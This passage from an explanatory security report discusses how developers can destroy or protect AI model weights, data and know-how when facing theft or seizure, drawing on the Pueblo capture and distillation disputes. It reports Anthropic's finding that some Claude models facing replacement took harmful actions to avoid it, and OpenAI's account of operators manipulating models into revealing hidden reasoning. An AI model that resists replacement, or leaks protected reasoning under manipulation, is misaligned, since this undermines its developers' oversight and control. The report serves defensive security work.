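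Apparently no one has published evidence of how well the limits work. Anthropic has not said how low they are, and none of these accounts describes a test in which someone tried to get a large file past them. The company has good reasons to keep the exact limits secret, but it could still publish a useful test result. For example, it could hire a team to try to smuggle out a dummy file the size of a model, then report how much got through before anyone noticed. It is also unclear whether other developers have comparable limits.

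### Cutting the connection

Once an owner notices a transfer, disconnecting the servers is usually the quickest safe response. It stops the copying over the network, leaves the owner's weights intact and can be undone in minutes if the alarm was false. Erasing a storage key would not stop a thief who was copying the weights from a running server.

Disconnection still has to happen before the copying ends. After the tip about its vendors, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy about a third of the full example model in that time, or all of the four-bit version. An automatic system could cut the connection within seconds, but its false alarms would cause outages.

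Disconnecting works only if the owner knows every route out of the building, including the management network. If an intruder might have a route the owner doesn't know about, the owner can also clear the accelerators' memory and shut the machines down. The stored weights can stay where they are, because machines without power can't send them anywhere.

Erasure has one clear advantage over disconnection. If a thief has taken the encrypted file out of the building but hasn't yet obtained its key, destroying every copy of that key would make the stolen file useless. The owner would keep the model by first encrypting another copy with a new key. This is the only situation in which destruction can still help after exfiltration, and it doesn't help if the thief took decrypted weights.

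An insider could copy the weights directly onto a portable drive, perhaps in only 17 minutes, and neither traffic limits nor disconnection would stop this. The owner has to prevent it with rules about who may enter, what they may carry and which ports work.

The owner might also learn of a theft long afterwards. The compression paper proposes hiding a mark in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding a mark to a layer took about a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training, although the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. If the stolen weights turned up, the mark could show which site had leaked them and roughly when. That would help the owner fix the weakness, but the thief would still have the model.

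### Warning of a physical seizure

Alarms, guards and cameras make an armed raid hard to miss, but the owner may have far less time to respond than the two and a half hours the Pueblo's crew had.

How much warning the staff get depends on where the first alarm is. Suppose raiders need two minutes to get from the fence to the building, three to break through its outer doors and five to force their way into the server room. An alarm on the fence gives the staff ten minutes. If the first working sensor is on the server room door, they have five. A barrier helps only if the alarm goes off before the attackers reach it, so moving a sensor outwards can add as much time as building another wall.

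Attackers may also avoid the alarms for a while by arriving in uniform, showing official papers or getting help from a guard. The first sign of trouble might then be someone unplugging a machine.

If a site's guards and machines normally report every 30 seconds, a remote team could notice within a minute or two that the site had gone silent. Silence alone is ambiguous, because an accidentally cut cable would also cause it. A fence alarm followed by silence is much stronger evidence of an attack. The site also has to sign its reports with a key protected by hardware, or attackers could send false reports that everything was normal.

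Cutting the outside connection does little to stop a seizure, because the attackers can carry the drives away. It can also prevent the owner from sending an erase command. So an owner who disconnects a site during a network theft should keep a separate channel that can carry only alarms and erase commands.

Traffic limits might still help after a seizure. In a reply to a reader, Rinberg speculates that if tamper-resistant enclosures destroyed the chips when someone opened them, captors would have to send the weights out over the limited connection, which would give the owner time to retake the site. Rinberg adds that this is probably wrong in some way, since a state might defeat the enclosures. The idea also depends on friendly forces arriving within days, which is unlikely in a country that has just seized the building.

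In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its published safety goals because it is building more of its own. The company had built a prototype of how its work would run on isolated networks, but had not given physical protection the same attention. It has not published target times for detecting a break-in or for guards to respond.

### Hardware stolen while switched off

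Alarms and erase commands can't protect a drive that is already switched off, such as a spare on a shelf, a failed drive awaiting disposal or one in a delivery van. Such a drive has to be protected before the theft, by encrypting it from its first day in use and keeping the key somewhere else.

An owner who has encrypted the weights and kept the key elsewhere can destroy the key days after the theft, as long as nobody has stolen it too. A regular count of drives, including broken ones, would be enough to discover the loss. If the drive holds an unencrypted checkpoint, though, the thief can read it as soon as they plug in the drive, and the owner can do nothing even if they notice the theft immediately.

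## Who should decide to destroy, and what would a mistake cost?

The best choice of decision-maker depends mostly on how much the owner would lose by destroying the weights by mistake. An owner that can replace the weights can destroy them on weak evidence, so it can leave the decision to one person on the site, or even to a sensor. An owner with no other copy needs much stronger evidence, and a raid may be over before anyone can gather it.

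### Four ways to hold the authority

The Department of Defense requires that American nuclear weapons always detonate on target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. The owner of model weights needs the same two guarantees from a destruction system, but they conflict because every safeguard against accidental erasure can also block a necessary erasure. The four main arrangements balance these needs differently.

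| Who decides | Speed | Exposure to coercion | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Under a second once a sensor fires | Nobody can threaten it, but attackers can fool it | Still works, and may go off by mistake if it treats silence as an attack |
| Officer on site | Seconds to minutes | High | Still works |
| Officer elsewhere | Minutes | Low, though captors can send false reports | Can withhold keys but not send an erase command |
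| Several people together | Slowest | Nobody can force one person to destroy, but captors can block destruction by detaining one or two | Fails if too few can reach each other |

Makers of hardware security modules disagree about how much to leave to a sensor. IBM's 4769 card erases its keys whenever a tamper sensor goes off, even by accident (IBM 2021). Thales' documentation page *Tamper Events* describes a module that by default only locks when someone opens the case or the temperature goes out of range. The owner can choose erasure instead, and a dead battery causes erasure under either setting. If the module only locks, its security officer can unlock it after a false alarm, but captors who hold the officer may be able to unlock it too.

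Requiring several people to agree makes wrongful destruction much less likely, but it also raises the risk that no one can order destruction in time. Suppose each of two people has an independent 80 per cent chance of being reachable in time. The chance that destruction can be ordered is 96 per cent if either may order it, but only 64 per cent if both must agree. If each has a 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong order in a given year, requiring both to agree reduces the chance of wrongful erasure that year from about 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent, assuming that their errors are unrelated.

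Military plans tend to authorise one person in advance to start destruction. *Emergency Plan*, an American Army training text, recommends clearly authorising the senior member present to start the plan, and assigns duties by position so that they don't depend on a particular person's presence. Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024) covers a vault of cipher keys in Norfolk, Virginia. The commander normally orders destruction, but the vault's managers are to receive authority to begin "without awaiting specific orders".

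The Navy plan is less clear than that phrase suggests. Another passage lets the managers act when the commander or a designated staff officer directs them to, and duty staff outside working hours have to contact the commander for guidance. A manager alone in the building at night could reasonably read the plan as allowing them to act on their own or as requiring them to wait for an order. A data centre's plan should state in one sentence which of these applies.

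Navy Reserve Forces Command requires two people when staff destroy material from drawers with two combinations. Both must accompany the material and sign a card afterwards, which makes it harder for one of them to keep something and report it destroyed. But one officer can order the destruction that these two people carry out. When a device erases a digital key, its signed record of the erasure can replace the second witness, so the owner doesn't have to wait for another person.

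### How sure does the owner need to be?

Suppose an alarm suggests that attackers are about to seize a site. If the alarm is real, the owner will lose the site whatever it does, and can only choose whether the attackers get usable weights. Let

- *p* be the probability that the alarm is real
- *F* be the cost of destroying the weights on a false alarm
- *L* be the loss if attackers capture usable weights
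- *e* be the share of that loss which destruction prevents.

The costs are then:

| | Alarm is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | (1 − *e*)*L* | *F* |
| Wait | *L* | 0 |

On average, destroying costs *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting costs *pL*. Destroying is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *peL*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eL*)

This is a standard way to decide under uncertainty. *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes a threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example with a loss of 100 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss, which puts the threshold at one in six.

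The weather-forecasting paper *GenCast* (2023) uses a slightly different rule. Someone preparing for a storm pays *C* whether or not it comes, so they should prepare when its probability exceeds *C*/*L*. The owner of a threatened site loses *F* only if the alarm is false, because a real seizure would take the site's copy anyway. So *p* must be the probability that attackers will actually get the weights, and an armed attack that the guards are sure to defeat counts as a false alarm.

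The table gives thresholds for an illustrative *L* of $5 billion and illustrative false-alarm costs. After a false alarm, an owner with a safe backup pays for an outage and some ruined hardware. An owner without one has to retrain the model and do without it in the meantime.

| | Safe backup (*F* = $20 million) | No backup (*F* = $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction prevents all the loss (*e* = 1) | 0.4% | 16.7% |
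| Destruction prevents a tenth of it (*e* = 0.1) | 3.8% | 66.7% |

A backup lowers the threshold about 40-fold when destruction works fully. The threshold rises again if *e* is low, for example because the erase command misses a rack of accelerators or because a spy copied the weights months earlier. The owner may not know about either problem, and would then destroy the weights on weaker evidence than it should.

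The thresholds also depend on whose losses count. If $4.5 billion of the $5 billion loss would fall on the public, a company that considered only its own losses would use *L* = $500 million. Even if destruction worked perfectly, its thresholds would be those in the bottom row. With no backup, it would wait until it was two-thirds sure, whereas the public would want it to act at 17 per cent. To address this difference, a government could write the threshold into a contract or regulation, or help pay for false alarms.

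On the other hand, *L* could far exceed $5 billion for a model that would help its captors build weapons of mass destruction. If it were $500 billion, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent even without a backup. Nobody can estimate such a loss with much confidence, so the rule is better for comparing arrangements than for setting an exact threshold.

### Most alarms will be false

Nobody appears to have published false-alarm rates for seizures of AI data centres. Suppose a site has one real seizure a century and one convincing false alarm a year. It would have 101 alarms a century, of which one is real, so *p* is about 1 per cent.

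If there is a safe backup and destruction is fully effective, the owner should destroy the weights at every alarm, even though 100 out of 101 alarms will be false. The chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent, which is above the threshold of 0.4 per cent. False alarms would cost $20 million a year, while destruction would prevent an average loss of $50 million a year (1 per cent of $5 billion). In the table's other three cases, an alarm alone does not justify destroying the weights.

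A second signal, such as guards failing to answer a call, could change that. Suppose they fail to answer in 90 per cent of real seizures but only 2 per cent of false alarms. Silence after an alarm is then 45 times as likely in a seizure as in a false alarm. The odds of a seizure rise from 1:100 to 45:100, which makes *p* about 31 per cent. That is enough to justify destruction even for an owner with no backup, if destruction still works fully.

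Waiting for the second signal can increase the owner's average gain even when a mistake costs little. An owner with a backup would gain an average of $30 million a year by destroying the weights at every alarm. If it waited for the guards' silence, it would miss one seizure in ten but almost never destroy the weights needlessly, and it would gain an average of about $45 million a year.

But waiting also uses up time, which lowers *e*. If the attackers got close enough during the call to halve the benefit of destruction, the threshold for the owner without a backup would rise from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent, still just below the 31 per cent. After a longer wait, *e* might fall to 0.1, and the owner would have to be 67 per cent sure to justify destruction that would achieve little. Similarly, by the time Bucher gave his delayed order on the Pueblo, he was much surer of the threat but his crew could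 destroy much less.

Erasing in stages, as RC-135 crews did, avoids some of this waiting. *F* is close to zero for an old checkpoint that nobody needs, so almost any alarm justifies erasing it. Under Navy Reserve Forces Command's plan, staff likewise start by destroying expired keys when a threat is potential, and destroy everything only when an attack is imminent.

### The trouble with backups

Backups make destruction affordable, but every backup is another target. The illustrative figures show how safe a backup has to be. Without one, the owner would not act on an alarm alone, and seizures would cost it an average of $50 million a year. With one, it would act on every alarm and pay $20 million a year for the false ones. The backup therefore saves $30 million a year. If a thief would also cause a $5 billion loss by stealing it, the saving disappears once the yearly chance of such a theft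 reaches

$30 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.6 per cent

This leaves out the backup's value after a fire or a seizure, so an owner could accept somewhat more risk. Still, an unencrypted copy in a second ordinary data centre would be a poor choice, because an enemy might be as likely to capture it as the first copy.

Encryption makes it easier to recover from destroying the weights by mistake. The owner can store encrypted copies in several distant places, keep the recovery key out of every data centre, and split that key into shares. The owner must then choose how many shares are needed to rebuild the key.

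Requiring every share of a key makes the key hard to steal but easy to lose. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which three trustees each held a share of the key, and all three shares were needed to count the votes. One trustee lost his, so nobody could count them, as Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The IACR held the election again, with voting from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). A model's owner could not fix the same mistake in a month. Since even professional cryptographers can lose a share, an owner should expect its custodians to lose one too.

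The table compares three schemes, assuming that each share has a 2 per cent chance of being lost and a 2 per cent chance of being stolen.

| Shares needed | Chance the owner can't rebuild the key | Chance a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring three of five shares protects against both loss and theft better than requiring two of three, but only if the losses and thefts are unrelated. If three custodians work in the same office, one raid could capture enough shares. Custodians should live in different places, preferably under more than one government, and the owner should regularly check that they still have their shares.

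A split recovery key also makes it safer to let one person order destruction. One officer alone can erase a site's key in seconds, while recovering the weights can take days and require three custodians to meet in person. Captors who arrest the local officer can't force that officer to restore the weights. If the officer panics and erases the key over a false alarm, the company loses a few days of service at that site.

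Commercial key services put more emphasis on preventing mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a customer's key. The key stops working for new requests during that time, but the customer can cancel the deletion, so captors could try to force an administrator to cancel it. A customer that supplies its own key material has a better option, because it can delete the material from the service and later import it again from a copy kept elsewhere. AWS also warns that backups of a customer's dedicated security modules may still contain deleted keys.

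### Using the erase command as a weapon

A saboteur who can trigger the destruction system doesn't need to write malicious software, because the owner has already installed the means of erasing everything. A similar attack hit Stryker, an American medical technology company, on 11 March 2026. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, to send a remote-wipe command to every connected device. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports a similar account from the security group Cisco Talos, and says another security firm attributed the attack to Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran. Companies use remote wiping to protect data on lost or stolen devices, so it is a form of emergency destruction.

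The attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo. Healthcare Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and did not recover until early April. One analyst put the quarter's sales about $317 million below expectations, though Lobo said the company had not lost business overall. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators, attributes much of a rise in manufacturing costs to idle production time. A wrongful erasure of weights with a good backup might likewise cause an expensive interruption followed by recovery.

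After the attack, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. This is good advice for laptops, since a company rarely has to wipe thousands of them within minutes. In a seizure, waiting for a second person could give the attackers time to take the weights. A reasonable compromise is to let one officer erase a single site but require two people to erase more than that. No command sent over a network should be able to erase the recovery copies.

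An attacker can also stage a false alarm to trigger destruction, without breaking into any computer. Drones over the fence and a cut cable might be enough. If someone did this every month, an owner who destroyed the weights each time would lose $240 million a year, nearly five times the average loss from real seizures in the example. Only about 1 in 1,200 alarms would then be real, which is below even the 0.4 per cent threshold. The owner would be right to stop reacting to that kind of alarm, but a patient raider could wait until then to attack. The owner therefore needs signals that are hard to stage from outside, such as several broken barriers within the building.

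Some saboteurs might be governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear it will give the rival overwhelming power. The methods it discusses range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. An erase command would appeal to such a state because it could sabotage the project without killing anyone and might look like an accident. The state would gain much less if the owner had offline recovery copies, because erasing a site would then cause a temporary outage, which the state could also cause by cutting the power.

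### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Anthropic also reports that in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and it hopes that preservation will reduce that risk.

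Destroying a copy of a model to keep it from captors would break this promise only if no other copy survived, because the promise concerns the weights rather than each place they are stored. The offline recovery copy could therefore also serve as the archive. It would also help the owner comply with a legal order to preserve the weights, though a court might want assurance that it is identical to the destroyed copy. The owner can provide this by recording a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand.

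The promise does give an owner more to protect for decades. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi points out that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take custody if the weights are still unsafe to release when the company ceases to exist. Those successors would need the recovery shares as well as the files, and the owner would have to choose its successors while it still had the time and money to check their security.

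Retired models can be easier to protect than current ones. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that the company retired that model on 5 January 2026. If a retired model no longer serves users, its weights don't need to be in a working data centre. The owner can move them to offline storage before any emergency, so that staff have one less model to destroy if the site is attacked.

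## Can training data and know-how be destroyed as well?

An owner can erase a stored set of training data as quickly as stored weights, but suppliers, contractors and users often have copies that the owner can't reach. Know-how is harder to destroy, because even if the owner erases code and documents, the people who worked with them remember much of what they contained. After capturing the Pueblo, North Korea learned a lot by using the ship's papers to question its technicians.

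### Four kinds of training data

Developers rarely publish the size of their training sets. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, spoke of getting the results of 40T of training data from 20T, presumably meaning trillions of tokens. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text take up 80 terabytes, 40 times as much as the example model. The sizes in the table are rough estimates for text, and images and video take up far more.

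| Kind of data | Who has copies | Size | What a thief gains | Who is harmed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone who collects it | Tens of terabytes | Little, apart from the developer's selection | The developer, slightly |
| Licensed or purchased data | The seller and often its other customers | Gigabytes to terabytes | Material that would otherwise cost money | The seller and the authors |
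| User data | The developer, and any company that passed the messages on | Up to several terabytes | Private information and examples of real use | The users |
| Data the developer made | The developer and its contractors | Gigabytes for expert examples, up to terabytes for model-generated sets | Abilities that took experts and computing power to teach | The developer, and the public if the data teaches dangerous skills |

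The most valuable training data may also take up the least space. A million expert examples of 8 kilobytes each would total 8 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The public text used for training is many thousands of times larger, and an adversary could collect most of it without stealing anything. A developer's filtered version would still be useful to a thief, because it shows which pages were kept and in what proportions.

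### What erasing a key can't reach

If the data sets are encrypted, destroying the key makes 80 terabytes unreadable as quickly as 2 terabytes. Each kind of data should have its own master key, so that staff can erase user data at an early alarm without stopping a training run that doesn't use it.

Emergency destruction works only on the developer's own copies of the training data. A company that sold the developer a collection of books still has the books, and a contractor that hired doctors to write medical examples may still have the drafts. The developer can require contractors to delete their copies when the work is done, but it can't easily check that they have, and it can't make them do it during a raid.

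The developer may not know who has copies of user data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that give customers unauthorised access to Claude, secretly save their conversations and sell the transcripts to other AI labs. It also alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its replies, and that some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If the allegation is true, those labs could erase every drive they own, but some of their users' data would already have passed through Anthropic's systems.

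A trained model also memorises some of its training data and can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times. Captors who had the weights could try to extract these passages even after the owner had erased the data set. Erasing the data therefore fully protects users only if the owner also erases the weights or never trained the model on private data.

### Why know-how spreads

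*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study of weight security to know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include training recipes and ways of cleaning data, but not the raw data sets or the weights.

An owner can keep weights on a few closely watched servers, but an insight is usually in several places, such as code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it. Some insights are also so brief that someone could reveal them in an overheard phone call. The researchers give the example of the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

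They list 44 ways to steal insights, adding six to RAND's original 38. The additions include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about human sources and judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees.

A thief can run a stolen model at once, but can apply stolen training insights to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of progress would need only an eighth as much computing power for the same result. They would still need enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the insights, so a small group would find them much less useful than a finished model.

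Some measures at the higher security levels work like emergency destruction done in advance. At the fourth of five levels, copies of sensitive data delete themselves or expire, and separate encryption keeps any one insider from reading everything. The fifth level bans remote work on the most sensitive insights and may require researchers to live on site. These rules would make it harder for a spy to approach the researchers, but they would also put the people who know the most inside the building an armed force might seize.

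### What the Pueblo's technicians were asked

Because the Pueblo's crew had to live aboard, the ship carried their personnel records, study materials for promotion and technicians' workbooks from earlier postings. NSA found that the North Koreans used these to direct their questioning of the crew. How much they learned from a crew member seemed to depend on what they already knew about the topic and on the training and postings listed in his service record.

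NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment USS Pueblo* reports that some of the technicians at first tried to mislead their captors about the cipher machines. One drew simplified diagrams of the KW-7 that left out details and contained errors, and the first interrogators didn't notice. Later a North Korean electronics expert, whom the technician called "sharp", pointed out the faults and told him to draw better ones. When the technician said he remembered little about how the machine generated its key, the expert produced the relevant diagrams from the captured manual and told him to explain them.

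Another technician explained the KWR-37 circuit by circuit. When the technician started on basic electronics, the expert interrupted to say he already knew it and told him to go on. The expert learned less about machines that weren't on the ship. The North Koreans had a list of these, but the crew knew little about most of them, and the interrogators seem to have stopped pressing once they believed this.

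NSA estimated that the maintenance technicians' explanations saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. The men who only operated the machines added little to the captured instructions. NSA also concluded that the technicians had revealed nothing about the machines that the captors could not eventually have learned from the hardware or the manuals. But on other subjects, such as the men's earlier postings and training schools, the captors learned things that were not in the captured papers.

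The crew's failure to destroy the machines and manuals probably did more damage than what they said under interrogation. NSA thought that having a KG-14 would spare Soviet codebreakers years of work on how it scrambled messages. The captured material also made the interrogation more effective. Without the manual, the technician's false diagrams might have gone undetected for longer, though the expert could still have checked them against the hardware.

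The staff of a captured data centre would be in a similar position. Captors wouldn't need them to explain how to run a standard model, but might question them about passwords, who holds the keys and how the developer trained the model. Erasing design documents would make false answers harder to check. Even a delay of three to six months could be useful, since some insights give an advantage for only weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

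Nobody can erase what people remember. But data-centre staff, unlike the Pueblo's crew, might be able to escape before the attackers arrive if evacuation is part of the plan. Once the encryption keys are destroyed, smashing a few more drives is unlikely to be worth the risk of an engineer being captured.

### Distillation, a loss without a capture

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering a building or breaking into a network. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most American developers forbid rivals to distill them.

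In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that this case involved 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy user might have.

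Of the allegations to which the accused company's reply is known, the one against Moonshot is the best supported, because two developers and the White House have all accused it. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September Anthropic again accused Moonshot, among other labs. Later that month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in their answers, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of this activity to Moonshot.

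Moonshot AI denies that its Kimi K3 model is a distilled copy. Huang attributed K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, another Moonshot team member, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record.

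Xia's point about timing is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, and an equally good one to any suggestion that K3 came from the campaign OpenAI saw in July. OpenAI's Dean Ball, a critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. But the timing is no defense against Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned earlier models and came five months before K3. Both replies also came before the September accusations.

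The accusers have the account records, so they are well placed to know who asked the questions, but they are also Moonshot's competitors and have published little that outsiders can check. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected in July to the lack of evidence, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted the same about OpenAI's claim. Moonshot probably collected answers from Claude, but how much those answers contributed to K3 is unknown.

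Emergency destruction can't prevent this kind of loss, because the rival takes only answers that the model has already sent out and the developer can't recall. Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't catch it either. If each exchange in the Alibaba case took up 8 kilobytes, the whole collection would be about 230 gigabytes, or 5 gigabytes a day. That is half a per cent of the terabyte of text that OpenAI produces daily by Rinberg's estimate. To limit further losses, a developer can check its customers' identities, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning.

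To distill a model, a rival must start with a capable one, and the result usually falls short of the original. An owner whose model has been distilled therefore still has good reason to keep the weights from being captured.

### What should go first

The Pueblo's crew destroyed the KL-47 most thoroughly, but NSA later judged that losing the machine's design did negligible damage, because the Soviet Union almost certainly already knew how it worked. The old keys in the safe, however, put about 117,000 messages at risk, not counting those sent on the KW-7.

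For a data centre under attack, a sensible order would be:

1. **Keys.** Erase the site's storage keys, which protect the weights, data and code together, and any passwords or keys that open other sites. People elsewhere should cancel those passwords at the same time.
2. **Weights in working memory.** Clear the accelerators and servers.
3. **Unencrypted user data.** Captors could use it against people who had no say in how it was stored.
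4. **Unencrypted code, training recipes and data the developer made.** Other copies and people's memories may give away some of this anyway, so destroying it achieves less.
5. **Licensed data**, if there is time. Public text can be left.

The first two steps should be automatic and take seconds. The others matter mainly if someone has broken the rules and left files unencrypted. User data ranks above the recipes because destroying one copy is less likely to keep the recipes secret. A developer might dispute this ranking, since the recipes are worth more to the company.

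This order applies when an attack is clearly under way. If the alarm is uncertain, staff can erase duplicate data sets along with the old checkpoints, which go first.

Much of the material on the list wouldn't have to be destroyed if it were never kept at the site. NSA called the needless capture of surplus equipment and material the most significant cryptographic loss from the Pueblo. A data centre that only runs finished models doesn't need training data, research code, design documents, other sites' passwords or shares of the recovery key. It should keep user conversations only as long as the service requires. Personnel files should be stored elsewhere, because captors could use them to decide whom to question and what to ask.

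A centre that trains models can't send all of this away, because training needs the data and the code. But the owner can bring in only the data sets that the current run uses and remove them when the run ends. A training centre holds more that could be captured than a centre that only runs models, so it should be located where capture is least likely.
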